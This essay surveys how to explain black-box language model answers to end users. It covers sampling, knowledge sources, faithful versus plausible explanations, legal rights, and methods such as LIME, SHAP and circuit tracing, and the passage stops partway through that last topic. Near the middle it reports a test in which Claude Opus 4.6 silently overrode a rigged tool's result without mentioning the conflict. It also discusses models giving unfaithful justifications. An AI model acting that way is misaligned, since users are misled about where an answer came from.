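# Explaining the Outputs of Black-Box Language Models to End Users

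## Why a language model's answer is hard to explain

A large language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to text. People use these models through chatbots, search engines and office software to get facts, summaries, medical advice and code. The reply is fluent and usually arrives within seconds, but it doesn't show how the model produced it. Explainable AI, the research field that tries to show how programs reach their outputs, developed around smaller programs with narrower jobs, such as deciding whether an email is spam. Language models are harder to explain. A developer can run experiments on a model for weeks, but an end user has only a few minutes to decide whether to act on an answer, with nothing to go on but the answer itself and perhaps some stated reasons.

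Answering the question "In which city was the architect of the Sydney Opera House born?" takes two facts, that Jørn Utzon designed the building and that he was born in Copenhagen. A user whose chatbot replies "Copenhagen" has the right city but almost no idea why the chatbot gave that answer.

### One token at a time

Models read and write tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (Liao and Vaughan, 2023) describes a language model by what it computes, which is the probability of a token given the text around it. In a chatbot, the model uses the text so far. After the opera house question, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. For example, "Copenhagen" might get 0.90 and "Aalborg", the Danish city where Utzon grew up, might get 0.04 (these numbers are invented). Software picks one token, adds it to the text and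 runs the model again, repeating this until the model produces a token that marks the end.

The software usually picks each token at random, weighted by probability, so "Aalborg" would come up about once in 25 tries. If it always took the most probable token, it would return nearly the same reply every time. According to *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025), the usual settings keep some randomness because it makes the text more varied and natural.

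The probabilities themselves come out of a long calculation with the model's parameters, the numbers that training has set. Nearly all current models use a design with the name "transformer", and Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, set out its central step, self-attention. Each token enters as a list of numbers. Three grids of parameters turn that list into a query, a key and a value. The model compares the token's query with the keys of the other tokens, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and replaces the token's list with the weighted sum of the values:

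$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_q}}\right)V$$

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values for the whole text, d_q is the length of one query, and softmax is the function that turns scores into weights. This step lets information from "Sydney Opera House" reach the end of the question, where the model predicts the next token. The model repeats the step layer after layer, with further arithmetic in between. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, a Chinese model, has 93 layers and 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active at a time.

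A training program, rather than a programmer, sets these parameters, adjusting them over a huge body of text until the model's probabilities fit the tokens that actually come next. Further training on specialised data or on people's ratings of replies adjusts them again, which changes the model's answers even when its size stays the same. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has the same 2.8 trillion parameters as Kimi K3 but more training, scored 3.5 points higher on *JFinBench* (2026), a test built from Japanese financial certification exams. Providers often do not disclose what an update changed, as Liao and Vaughan point out, so an explanation that fitted a chatbot's behaviour in spring may not fit the chatbot of the same name in autumn.

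Many current models also write a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before the final answer. For the opera house example, the trace might read, "The architect was Jørn Utzon. Utzon was born in Copenhagen. So the answer is Copenhagen." The programmer Armin Ronacher remarked in August 2026 that the industry has made these traces sound exotic when they "really are just text". The model generates the trace in the same token-by-token loop as the answer, and special markers separate the two. The model predicts the answer from text that includes the trace, so the trace can change the answer, but that does not establish that it describes how the model reached the answer.

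### Where the facts come from

A language model can state many facts when given only the question. It does this using parametric knowledge, which *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2026) describes as knowledge encoded in the model's weights, or parameters, during training. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an early test for this knowledge, called LAMA, in which researchers gave a model sentences with a missing word, such as "Dante was born in [Mask]", and checked how high the correct word ranked among its predictions.

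*KScope* (2025) sorts a model's knowledge into consistent, conflicting and absent, though a model may consistently give a wrong answer. In its tests on fairly small models, consistent knowledge was more common than conflicting knowledge, and when a model's answers conflicted, the correct one was usually among them. A user who asks once sees only one answer and can't tell which of the three cases applies.

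The other source is retrieval. A search system finds passages that seem relevant, software places them before the question, and the model continues from there. The material can also come from a knowledge graph, which stores facts that each link two things by a named relation. Each fact is called a triple and is written as (subject, relation, object), for example (Sydney Opera House, architect, Jørn Utzon).

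A model given a document still uses its parametric knowledge. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested how the two combine, using 450 factual questions, each paired with a false sentence. When the models saw only the false sentence and the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated the falsehood 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When they first gave their own answer and then saw the same sentence as a "new source", the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. Models were less likely to abandon famous facts than obscure ones. In this second set-up, Llama 4 Maverick accepted the falsehood for about 85% of the least-viewed Wikipedia subjects and 54% of the most-viewed. When the prompt told the models to use their own knowledge, the rate of following the false sentence dropped to between 6% and 71%, depending on the model.

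So whether an answer comes from a retrieved document or from the model's weights can depend on the order of a conversation, or on a line of instructions that the application's developer wrote and the user never sees. Jeripity Venkata could tell the two sources apart only because the documents were false. If a search returns a page that correctly gives Utzon's birthplace, the page and the weights both supply "Copenhagen", and the answer alone doesn't show which one the model used. Augenstein reports that such conflicts between sources are rare in realistic retrieval, which is good for accuracy but makes it harder to identify an answer's source. Specialist methods don't settle the question either. When Augenstein and colleagues traced predictions back to training examples and, separately, to individual units inside the network, the two methods pointed to different knowledge.

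Retrieval helps overall. Supporting passages made models more consistently correct on every dataset in *KScope*. In some cases, though, probably those with long passages, a model given the passage moved closer to random guessing.

### Withheld models and unreadable ones

People use "black box" for two different obstacles, and it matters which one they mean because the remedies differ.

One reason is secrecy. Companies sell access to their strongest models but keep the weights private, and often the size and origin of the training data too. They also withhold the reasoning trace. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw chain of thought of its Claude models. Developers can get a summary written by a different model, but on the newest models they have to request it. Several of these models may also refuse to write out their internal reasoning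 in a reply. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar policy, with raw reasoning hidden and summaries available on request, and Google's *Gemini thinking* offers summaries of the model's "raw thoughts". The raw reasoning is already an indirect account of the model's computation, and a summary is further removed from it.

Anthropic's stated reason is to prevent misuse, while Google's was partly tidiness. When developers complained that Google had replaced Gemini's full traces with summaries, product manager Logan Kilpatrick said that very few Gemini app users read the traces, according to VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind*. He may well be right, which suggests that publishing the full traces would help developers and auditors more than it would help most end users.

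The other obstacle is that a model's computation is hard to understand, even when nothing about it is secret. Anyone with enough hardware can download Kimi K3 and inspect every parameter. Reading them all at one per second would take about 89,000 years and still not reveal where the model holds Utzon's birthplace, because it does not store facts in labelled places. Working out what each parameter does for each kind of input is computationally intractable, according to *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*. Researchers have methods for looking inside a model, but these give partial results and are made for specialists. Open models can also come with their full reasoning traces. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells developers how to pass on the complete reasoning of gpt-oss, which OpenAI released for download, but OpenAI does not offer this for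 its hosted models. Users of such an open model can read everything it wrote and still not fully know what it computed.

A law that forced companies to publish their weights would therefore remove the first obstacle but not the second. It would also cover only part of the system. Liao and Vaughan observe that an application may combine several models with a search engine and filters, and that a change to any of them can change the answer.

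### What an older classifier offered

Explaining the output of earlier systems was a much simpler problem. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (Pafla, Larson and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of an urgent-care clinic that uses a score to decide whether a patient with chest pain should see a cardiologist the same day. An abnormal heart tracing (ECG) adds 1, a raised level of troponin (a protein that signals heart damage) adds 1, an age above 65 adds 0.5, and a clear non-cardiac cause subtracts 1. Patients with a score of 2 or more see a cardiologist that day.

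A nurse enters an abnormal ECG and an age above 65, with the troponin result still pending. The score is 1.5, so the patient does not qualify for the fast track. When the result comes back raised, the nurse updates that field and the score becomes 2.5. If the physician asks why, the nurse can explain it fully in one sentence, and anyone in the room can check the explanation.

In this invented scenario, the clinic then adds a chatbot, which recommends the fast track and gives sensible-sounding reasons. When the physician asks what would happen if only the troponin were normal, the chatbot replies that it would depend on the overall picture. Pafla and colleagues object that the chatbot's reasons don't commit it to anything, though they say they are not arguing that simple scores are good and language models bad. In the score, each factor has a fixed effect on the result, so a user can predict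 what a change will do and check whether the system behaves as predicted.

Most classifiers before language models were more complicated than this score, but they usually kept two of its conveniences: a known list of inputs and a single output. Explanation methods relied on both. LIME, one of the best known, makes many slightly altered copies of an input, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model that imitates the complicated one in that neighbourhood. Atakishiyev and colleagues write the aim as a trade-off:

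$$\arg\min_{g}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g; \mathcal{N}_x) + \lambda\,\Omega(g)$$

Here f is the original model, g is the simple stand-in, and 𝒩ₓ is the neighbourhood of the input x. The first term measures how badly g imitates f in that neighbourhood, the second penalises g for being complicated, and λ sets the balance between them. This works fairly well for a spam filter. If deleting the word "prize" from an email lowers the probability of spam from 0.9 to 0.4, that gives the user a reason they can understand.

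Methods of this family are hard to apply to the opera house question because its words are not independent features that can be removed one at a time. Without "Sydney", it is a question about some other opera house, or about none. The output is also a problem, because text has no natural numerical value. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) adapts these methods to generated text, which first requires choosing a way to turn each output into a number. The choice matters because if one copy of the question yields "Copenhagen" and another yields "the Danish capital", a count of shared words registers a complete change, while a measure of meaning registers none.

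Chatbots also usually reply with more than one word. A typical reply might add that Utzon was born in 1918, grew up in Aalborg, won the design competition in 1957 and resigned from the project in 1966. Each claim could be right or wrong independently, and each could have come from a different source, such as the birth year from a retrieved page and the resignation from the model's weights. A single explanation for the whole paragraph would be too coarse to help someone who needs to rely on one date.

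A chatbot may also answer the same question differently a minute later, simply because its words are sampled at random, whereas a spam filter gives the same email the same score until someone retrains it. Small changes in the question's wording can also change the answer. An explanation of why the model answered "Copenhagen" on one occasion therefore doesn't cover the "Aalborg" that another user got.

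The last difference, and the one most likely to mislead, is that a chatbot gives reasons whenever a user asks, and they read well whether or not they are true. A spam filter's decision had no explanation unless someone did separate work to produce one. Liao and Vaughan reproduce an example in which an early version of GPT-4 gave contradictory explanations for the same task when the input varied, each justifying the output the model had just produced. They also found that ChatGPT's justifications often had little to do with its internal process. Those models are more than three years old, and newer ones may do better, but the justification still comes from the same next-token loop as the answer. Nothing in that loop requires a plausible justification to also be faithful, meaning that it reports what actually produced the answer.

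### Recalled, looked up or guessed

A model could have arrived at the answer "Copenhagen" in at least three ways, and the user would see the same word each time.

A language model may have recalled its answer, and it can do this in more than one way. To give the birthplace of a building's architect, it might first retrieve the architect, Utzon, and then his birthplace, Copenhagen, or it might go straight from the building to Copenhagen. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, warn that the first and last items of such a chain may have appeared together in the training data, so that the model simply learned the association. They therefore removed test questions whose first and last items might have appeared together. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes "shortcut neurons" that link the two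 items directly, which researchers discovered when their attempts to edit a model's facts failed. With such a shortcut, someone could correct the model's record of who designed a building and still get the old architect's birthplace.

Asking a model to write out its steps does not establish which route it took, since recent models can often answer without them. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, from January 2026, tested models on questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" and required them to answer immediately, with no reasoning trace. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the two-step questions and 34% of the three-step questions correctly. A model that writes two steps about Utzon may therefore have been able to give the same answer without writing either.

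A model that correctly answers "Copenhagen" when asked where the architect Jørn Utzon was born may have looked the answer up, in which case the user could read the source page. It may also have guessed. Yang and colleagues list guesses from frequency as another source of undeserved success, and "Copenhagen" is a very good guess for a Danish architect because it is by far the largest city in Denmark. A model that had picked up only that Utzon was Danish could therefore get his birthplace right. It would give the same answer just as fluently for Johan Otto von Spreckelsen, the Danish architect of the Grande Arche in Paris, and it would be wrong, because he was born in Viborg.

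## What users need from an explanation

A user who doubts the answer "Copenhagen" will probably ask the chatbot "Why?" That question can mean at least three things, and a good reply to one of them may not help a user who meant another.

A user who is told where the architect Jørn Utzon was born may ask why the model gave that answer. A true reply would describe something that happened in the software, for example that the model continued from a retrieved web page about Utzon, or that it produced the city that most often appears near the words "Danish architect". The user may instead be asking why the answer is true, and a biography that gives Utzon's birthplace can show that without mentioning the model. Or the user may want to know when to rely on the system. A track record helps with that, for example that the chatbot gets the birthplaces of famous architects right 97% of the time and those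 of obscure ones 60% of the time (invented figures).

A user who learns that the chatbot guessed Utzon's birthplace still doesn't know whether he was born in Copenhagen. Reading the biography confirms that he was, but doesn't tell the user whether to trust the chatbot on von Spreckelsen. Knowing that the chatbot gets 97 answers in 100 right doesn't tell the user whether this one is correct.

Miller's (2017) review of philosophical and psychological research, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, treats an explanation as the answer to a why-question. A justification shows why a decision is good and may leave out how the system reached it. Liao and Vaughan distinguish a mechanistic understanding of how a system works from a functional understanding of what it can do. Chatbots blur these distinctions because their replies to "why?" usually give reasons to think the answer is true. Liao and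 Vaughan see value in such justifications when they are truthful, and a user who only wants a correct answer may need nothing more. But these justifications mislead users who take them for an account of what the model did.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it describes what produced the answer, and plausible if it convinces the reader. It can be either one without the other.

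Suppose a user asks where the architect of the Sydney Opera House was born, and a model answers "Copenhagen" because Copenhagen has a well-known opera house and the words often occur together in the training text. When the user asks why, the model writes that Jørn Utzon designed the Sydney Opera House and was born in Copenhagen. This explanation is plausible and both statements are true, but it is unfaithful because neither fact played any part in the answer. If a researcher traced the computation and told the user that the answer came from the words "opera house", that explanation would be faithful, but many users would find it so odd that they would think it was a mistake. It would still be more useful to someone about to ask where the architect of another opera house was born, because it shows that the model could wrongly answer "Copenhagen" again.

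Miller points out that the person giving an explanation and the person receiving it can want different things. A developer who mainly wants users to trust a system may do better with a convincing explanation than with the true one. Liao and Vaughan set a minimum standard that rules this out. They say a good explanation is relatively faithful, understandable to the recipient and useful for their goals. They allow that the required faithfulness varies. Somebody debugging a model needs more of it than somebody using a chatbot for a low-stakes task.

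### What people expect when they ask why

The most important finding in Miller's survey of more than 250 publications is that people explain by contrast. They ask why one thing happened rather than another, even when they don't state the alternative. Philosophers call the thing that happened the "fact" and the expected alternative the "foil". In Miller's example, someone asks, "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" The reply "because she was hot" works if the foil is leaving the door closed, but not if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain either choice.

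"Why Copenhagen?" also has several possible foils, and each calls for a different explanation of about one sentence. A user who knows that Utzon grew up in Aalborg needs to be told that the question was about where he was born, not where he grew up. One who expected "Sydney" needs to be told that it was about the architect, not the building. For a user who got "Aalborg" from the same chatbot yesterday, the explanation may be that the software picks its tokens partly at random.

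Contrast also makes explaining easier. Miller imagines a program that labels pictures of arthropods. To explain why it labelled an image "spider" rather than "beetle", it only has to point out that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six, whereas a complete account would also have to cover eyes, wings and stinger. But somebody has to work out the foil. Reading "Why Copenhagen?" as "Why Copenhagen rather than anything else?" doesn't help, because a full answer would have to list every cause. Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller cites, also think that people sometimes ask why-questions that have no foil, out of curiosity, and that these call for an unbroken causal chain. A user who has a surprising answer and a decision to make is probably not asking that kind of question.

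People also expect an explainer to select one or two causes. Almost nobody wants every cause of an event, and most adults can explain to a child why a bouncing ball stops without going back to the Big Bang. Miller concludes that extracting and displaying a causal chain is not the same as explaining, and that for most AI models it is unreasonable to expect a lay user to interpret one. This counts against giving end users a full record of a model's computation or a reasoning trace of several thousand words. However, whoever selects the causes can pick flattering ones, so the reader needs some way to check them.

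Miller also found that "probabilities probably don't matter", in the sense that people find a statistical pattern less satisfying than a cause. This finding concerns explanations of why something happened, so it is not an argument against showing users how confident a system is. Users deciding when to rely on a chatbot need to know how likely it is to be right, and a well-founded probability is direct information about that.

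Finally, explaining is part of a conversation, in which the explainer adjusts to what the listener already believes and the listener can ask further questions. Existing designs support this poorly. *User-Centric Design Paradigms for Trust and Control in Human-LLM-Interactions* (Belosevic, 2025) surveyed 60 papers on giving users more control over language models, 12 of which centred on explanations. Most of the explanation designs offered one type of explanation, for one output at a time, and gave users little means of questioning it. They also rarely helped users learn what kinds of mistakes the model tends to make.

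Miller's evidence comes from people explaining things to other people. It is reasonable to argue that people expect the same from software, but this evidence does not show that they do. People may also like an explanation that doesn't help them catch wrong answers, and only experiments on reliance can show whether it helps.

### A bank of user questions

Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, started from the questions that users ask (this is Sarah Miller, not the Tim Miller of the review). They went through the explanation methods then available and wrote down which questions each could answer. To these they added questions about a system's data, output and performance, which made nine categories. They then took the list to 20 designers at IBM who worked on AI products. Applied to the opera house, the categories look like this:

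| Category | What a user might ask |
|---|---|
| Input | What text did the developer train the model on? |
| Output | What kinds of answer can the chatbot give? |
| Performance | How often does it get birthplaces right? |
| How | How does it answer factual questions in general? |
| Why | Why did it answer "Copenhagen"? |
| Why not | Why didn't it answer "Aalborg"? |
| What if | What would it answer if the question named Utzon? |
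| How to be that | What is the smallest change to the question that would produce "Aalborg"? |
| How to still be this | How far could the wording change without changing the answer? |

The interviews yielded 170 user questions, of which 124 fitted the nine categories. Most of the categories concern why the model gave its answer, while the performance and input categories mainly concern when to rely on it. None covers whether the answer is true, such as whether Utzon really was born in Copenhagen, which is understandable because the list was based on algorithms that describe models rather than the world. But the designers reported that users of decision-support tools most often wanted explanations to get further insight or evidence. A designer of a clinical tool said that doctors wanted "more discussions about the output, rather than how you get there". A supply-chain designer said that users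 need the reason for a predicted delay because it determines what they do next. For example, they can do nothing about bad weather but might fix a smaller problem with a quick phone call.

The clinical designer's team found that it helped to copy the way doctors look for evidence. A doctor finds a paper, checks that its patients resemble the current one, and reads its conclusion about the treatment. With that design, the designer said, "the black box kind of disappears". The model was still a black box, although doctors no longer saw it as one. Liao and colleagues also report that product teams tend to worry that users will trust a system too little, and want explanations that increase adoption.

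All of this is second-hand evidence from designers at one company, collected before chatbots became common. In practice, it has served as a planning tool. In *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021) developed a procedure in which a product team starts with its users' questions and then chooses explanation techniques to match. They demonstrated it on a system for predicting adverse events in healthcare.

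### How users question real answers

Records of what users type to chatbots give more direct evidence. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) covers 489,283 pairs of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message, taken from two sets of real conversations that ran up to October 2025. A language model sorted the 368,644 replies that followed a checkable claim or recommendation. In 71.3% of these, the user continued without questioning the answer, which Biswas and Lin count as accepting it. In the other 28.7%, the user asked for support or confirmation ("What is your source?"), disputed the answer, or proposed an alternative.

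A user who requests a source is asking why the answer is true. With a challenge such as "I thought he was from Aalborg", the user supplies the foil, the alternative they had in mind, which would otherwise be hard to infer. A general account of Utzon's life would not address either message. The study has no separate category for questions about how the model works, so it can't show how often users ask them.

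The answers gave users little to check. About 31.9% of them invoked research, experts, reports or some other authority, but only 1.33% contained a written web address. In a small audit, the software that detected mentions of authority was right only about two thirds of the time. Correcting for that lowers the 31.9% to roughly 21%, which is still 16 times the share with a web address. Some links were probably also missing from the data. In the records from Perplexity, a search chatbot, 39.8% of the answers with citation-like wording had no source preserved. The gap was therefore probably smaller on users' screens, though a great many links would have to be missing to close it.

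Users' doubt also varied widely between conversations. Biswas and Lin looked at conversations with at least five such exchanges and found that users questioned more than 70% of the answers in the most sceptical tenth. Conversations about technical help and information seeking fell into that group more than twice as often as conversations about writing.

The 28.7% does not measure how often users successfully check answers. A user who asks "Are you sure?" is asking the same system that produced the answer, and one who silently looks it up in another tab is counted as accepting it. The data also includes only conversations that people chose to share. Even so, if users let most answers pass without comment, designers can't wait for users to ask before showing the evidence.

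### Explanations for developers and for users

Ehsan and Riedl (2024) argue in *Explainable AI Reloaded* that end users have little to gain from attempts to open the black box. They begin with a high-school student who wanted to know whether ChatGPT could help with his homework. Ehsan tested ChatGPT by asking it to summarise one of his own papers. The summary listed invented authors, which he noticed at once. It also described a framework with three dimensions, "social, technical, and cultural". The paper had only the first two, but the error was plausible enough that he almost missed it.

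Ehsan and Riedl judge an explanation by its actionability, meaning what the user can do with it, such as changing the input, contesting a decision or learning when to use the system. They say that many explanations in real products have failed this test because they gave users information they already had, took too much effort to verify or led to nothing users could act on. OpenAI has published research on what makes individual units, or neurons, in a language model respond, but Ehsan and Riedl ask what a user such as Nadeem could do with the knowledge of what activates neuron #2142, and it is hard to think of anything.

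Their alternatives work from outside the model. One is to show users how other people have responded to its outputs. A salesperson whose software recommends a price may learn more from knowing that 65% of colleagues rejected its recommendations than from a list of the factors behind the price. Another is to ask the model narrower questions whose answers the user can check more easily. If a chatbot can't correctly name the architect of the Sydney Opera House, its answer about the architect's birthplace deserves little trust. A third is to tell users where a system is likely to fail, much as a map of Wi-Fi dead zones shows people where not to sit. All of these mainly help users decide when to rely on the system.

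The argument is strongest against showing users a model's raw internals. Ehsan and Riedl leave room for a tool that turns a model's internal activity into something a layperson can follow, so they object partly to how the internals are presented. Actionability is also a weak test on its own, because people can act on a false explanation. Ehsan and Riedl accept explanations generated without any access to the model. Such explanations may be good enough for homework, but someone who appeals a loan refusal using the wrong reason wastes the appeal.

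Sheth, Roy and Gaur (2023), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, make a similar distinction from an engineering perspective. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that most affected the output, and related methods help developers diagnose faults. Sheth and colleagues think these methods have limited value for end users because they don't use the terms of the user's field or task. For example, if a patient writes, "I've barely slept for three weeks", and a model flags possible depression, a saliency map might highlight "barely" and "slept". A clinician would get more from being told that the message matches the questionnaire item on trouble sleeping, at the level "nearly every day". This is a user-level explanation, meaning one that uses concepts the user already works with.

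Sheth and colleagues assert this division more than they test it, and it isn't absolute, since anyone can understand why "prize" is highlighted in a spam email. But a developer can spend a week investigating a highlighted word, while a clinician has to decide what to do for the patient today. They propose building in knowledge from outside the model, including process knowledge, the ordered steps that experts expect a decision to follow.

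### What the law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that rest solely on automated processing of their personal data and have legal or similarly significant effects. In the leading case, an Austrian operator refused a customer, known as CK, a phone contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her creditworthiness too low. The agency told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and the score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good. Because the actual assessment had led to a refusal, the Vienna court saw clear signs that this information was false, which would make the explanation unfaithful.

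In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, that people such as CK have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this right, the court held, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

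The judges' view of a good explanation was close to Miller's findings and included both selection and contrast, but they also required an explanation to describe the procedure actually applied. They did so because the GDPR lets people contest automated decisions, which nobody can do properly without knowing the grounds.

Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adds a second right. As reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, it applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from a high-risk AI system, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then give that person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, this right can apply even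 when a human made the final decision. It covers the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, in areas such as employment, education, essential services and law enforcement, except those listed under critical infrastructure.

Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment in July 2026 postponed much of the Act, but according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the delay for high-risk systems covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it has formally applied since August. However, the postponed sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, which for Annex III start only on 2 December 2027. Until then, an organisation could argue that no system yet counts as high-risk and that Article 86 therefore covers none, so it would be unwise to count on the right before that date.

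Neither right covers most uses of chatbots. When someone looks up an architect's birthplace, summarises a paper, writes code or asks about a symptom, no organisation is making a decision about them. A patient who asks a chatbot whether chest pain needs a doctor has far more at stake than CK did, but has no right under either rule to an explanation of the reply. Both rights also belong to the person affected by a decision, not to the person who reads the model's output. If a recruiter uses a chatbot to rank applicants, a rejected applicant may be able to demand an explanation. The recruiter has no such right, but will need an explanation to answer the applicant. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) describes a duty that does apply to ordinary chatbots, in force since 2 August 2026, to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system.

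### Requirements for a useful explanation

Researchers have proposed four main ways to help users of language models: show how the model reached its answer, tie the answer to facts in a knowledge graph, make the answer follow a written procedure, or give sources and a confidence level instead of an explanation. Five requirements apply to these proposals.

1. Anything presented as the reason for an answer should be faithful. A justification can still be useful, but users should be able to tell that it is one.
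2. Users should be able to ask about the alternative they had in mind and get a reply that addresses it.
3. The explanation should be short and should use concepts that its reader already works with.
4. Users should be able to check it against something other than the model's own word, in the few minutes they have.
5. It should lead to appropriate reliance, which means that users accept the system's correct answers and reject its wrong ones.

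## The view that an explanation should show how the model reached its answer

Many researchers in explainable AI consider faithfulness the most important requirement for an explanation. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, warns that unfaithful explanations can hide a model's failures and give users unjustified confidence. On this view, explanations are valuable mainly because they help users notice when the process that produced an answer went wrong, and users can't learn this from a reason that played no part in that process.

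### Why the real process matters

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chatbot recalls an architect's birthplace 80 times in 100, guesses that it was the country's capital the other 20 times, and follows every answer with a similar, confident biography. Reading the biography doesn't help a user tell whether the answer was a guess, so the chance that it was remains 20%. Suppose also that an imperfect tool reports how the chatbot got its answer. It correctly reports a guess for 15 of the 20 guesses and wrongly reports one for 4 of the 80 recalled answers. When the tool reports a guess, the chance that the chatbot guessed is 15 in 19, or 79%. When it doesn't, the chance is 5 in 81, or 6%. An explanation can therefore be useful without being perfectly faithful, but it must vary with the process that produced the answer.

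The argument is strongest for answers that nobody can look up, unlike Utzon's birthplace, which a user could check in an encyclopaedia. For example, a recruiter's chatbot might rank an applicant low because of her postcode but give her short work history as the reason. Her work history really is short, so checking it would not reveal that the chatbot used her postcode.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a case from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers asked the model to solve a simple arithmetic problem with a code tool, which they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model answered 491 and didn't mention the conflict. Checking the answer would reveal no error, but a user would believe that the tool had confirmed it. If the model did the same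 on a harder problem, where its own arithmetic was wrong and the tool was right, the user would get a wrong number and think it came from the tool.

Researchers can find out how the model reached its answer either by studying it with separate tools or by prompting it for a description of what it did.

### Perturbation methods, LIME and SHAP

The simplest tools treat the model as a sealed box. They delete or mask parts of the input and measure how the output changes. For the question "In which city was the architect of the Sydney Opera House born?", the output to measure could be the probability of "Copenhagen". Blanking out "architect", "Sydney" or both might give these invented results:

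| Words left in the question | Probability of "Copenhagen" |
|---|---|
| "architect" and "Sydney" | 0.90 |
| "Sydney" only | 0.30 |
| "architect" only | 0.20 |
| neither | 0.05 |

Deleting "architect" lowers the probability by 0.60, and deleting "Sydney" lowers it by 0.70. The two drops add up to 1.30, but deleting both words lowers it by only 0.85. The method overcounts because each word has most of its effect only when the other is present.

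LIME fits its simple stand-in model to all four rows at once, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original. With a weight of 1 for the full question, 1/2 for each copy that lacks one word and 1/4 for the copy that lacks both, the best fit is

$$g = -0.15 + 0.45\,a + 0.55\,s$$

where a is 1 if "architect" is present and 0 if not, and s does the same for "Sydney". A user would see both words highlighted, "Sydney" slightly more strongly. The formula gives 0.85 for the full question, which is close to the true 0.90. For the question with neither word it gives −0.15, which is impossible for a probability. LIME accepts this because its formula only has to work near the original question.

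SHAP divides the credit using a rule that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing a team's winnings. It adds the words in every possible order and averages what each one contributes. If "architect" comes first, it raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.20, a gain of 0.15. If it comes second, it raises it from 0.30 to 0.90, a gain of 0.60. Its score is the average, 0.375. For "Sydney", the gains are 0.25 and 0.70, which average 0.475. The two scores add up to exactly 0.85, the full difference between having both words and having neither. For any number n of words, the score of word i is

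$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

N is the set of all the words, S is any group of them without i, and v is the output when only that group is present. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly that group comes before i. The full question has 12 words and therefore 4,096 versions. For a 200-word prompt, the number of versions has 61 digits, so the software tests a sample.

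These scores still don't show how the words interact. Alone, "architect" adds 0.15 and "Sydney" adds 0.25, a total of 0.40, but together they add 0.85. More than half of the effect comes from the combination, as one would expect when the two words together identify one man. Sun describes explanations that score pairs of words to show such interactions. In a fact-checking example, highlighting the name "Rodney" doesn't show that the model matched the Rodney in the claim with the Rodney in the evidence.

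Perturbation measures the model's behaviour instead of relying on the model's own account of it. It can work on a hosted model whose weights are secret, as long as the provider returns probabilities or someone samples enough answers to estimate them. It also suits contrastive questions. If a user asks "Why not Aalborg?", the only change needed is to measure the gap between the probabilities of "Copenhagen" and "Aalborg".

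But the scores show which words mattered, not how the model used them. "Architect" and "Sydney" would probably matter whether the model recalled Utzon's birthplace or worked out only that the architect was Danish and guessed. Someone would have to examine the model's internal computations to tell which it did.

### Circuit tracing

While a model processes a question, it produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token at every layer. A circuit is a small part of the network that accounts for one behaviour. Circuits are hard to find because individual neurons rarely correspond to single ideas. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that an interpretable feature is typically a mixture of extremely many neurons, each with its own nonlinear response.

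One common solution is a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that rewrites an activation h as a sum of a few learned directions:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i\,d_i$$

Each d is a direction that represents one feature, each f is the strength of that feature, and b is a constant. Training pushes nearly all the strengths to zero. Researchers can use these features to trace a circuit roughly as follows.

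1. They run the model on the question and record its activations.
2. They rewrite each activation as a short list of active features.
3. They label each feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.
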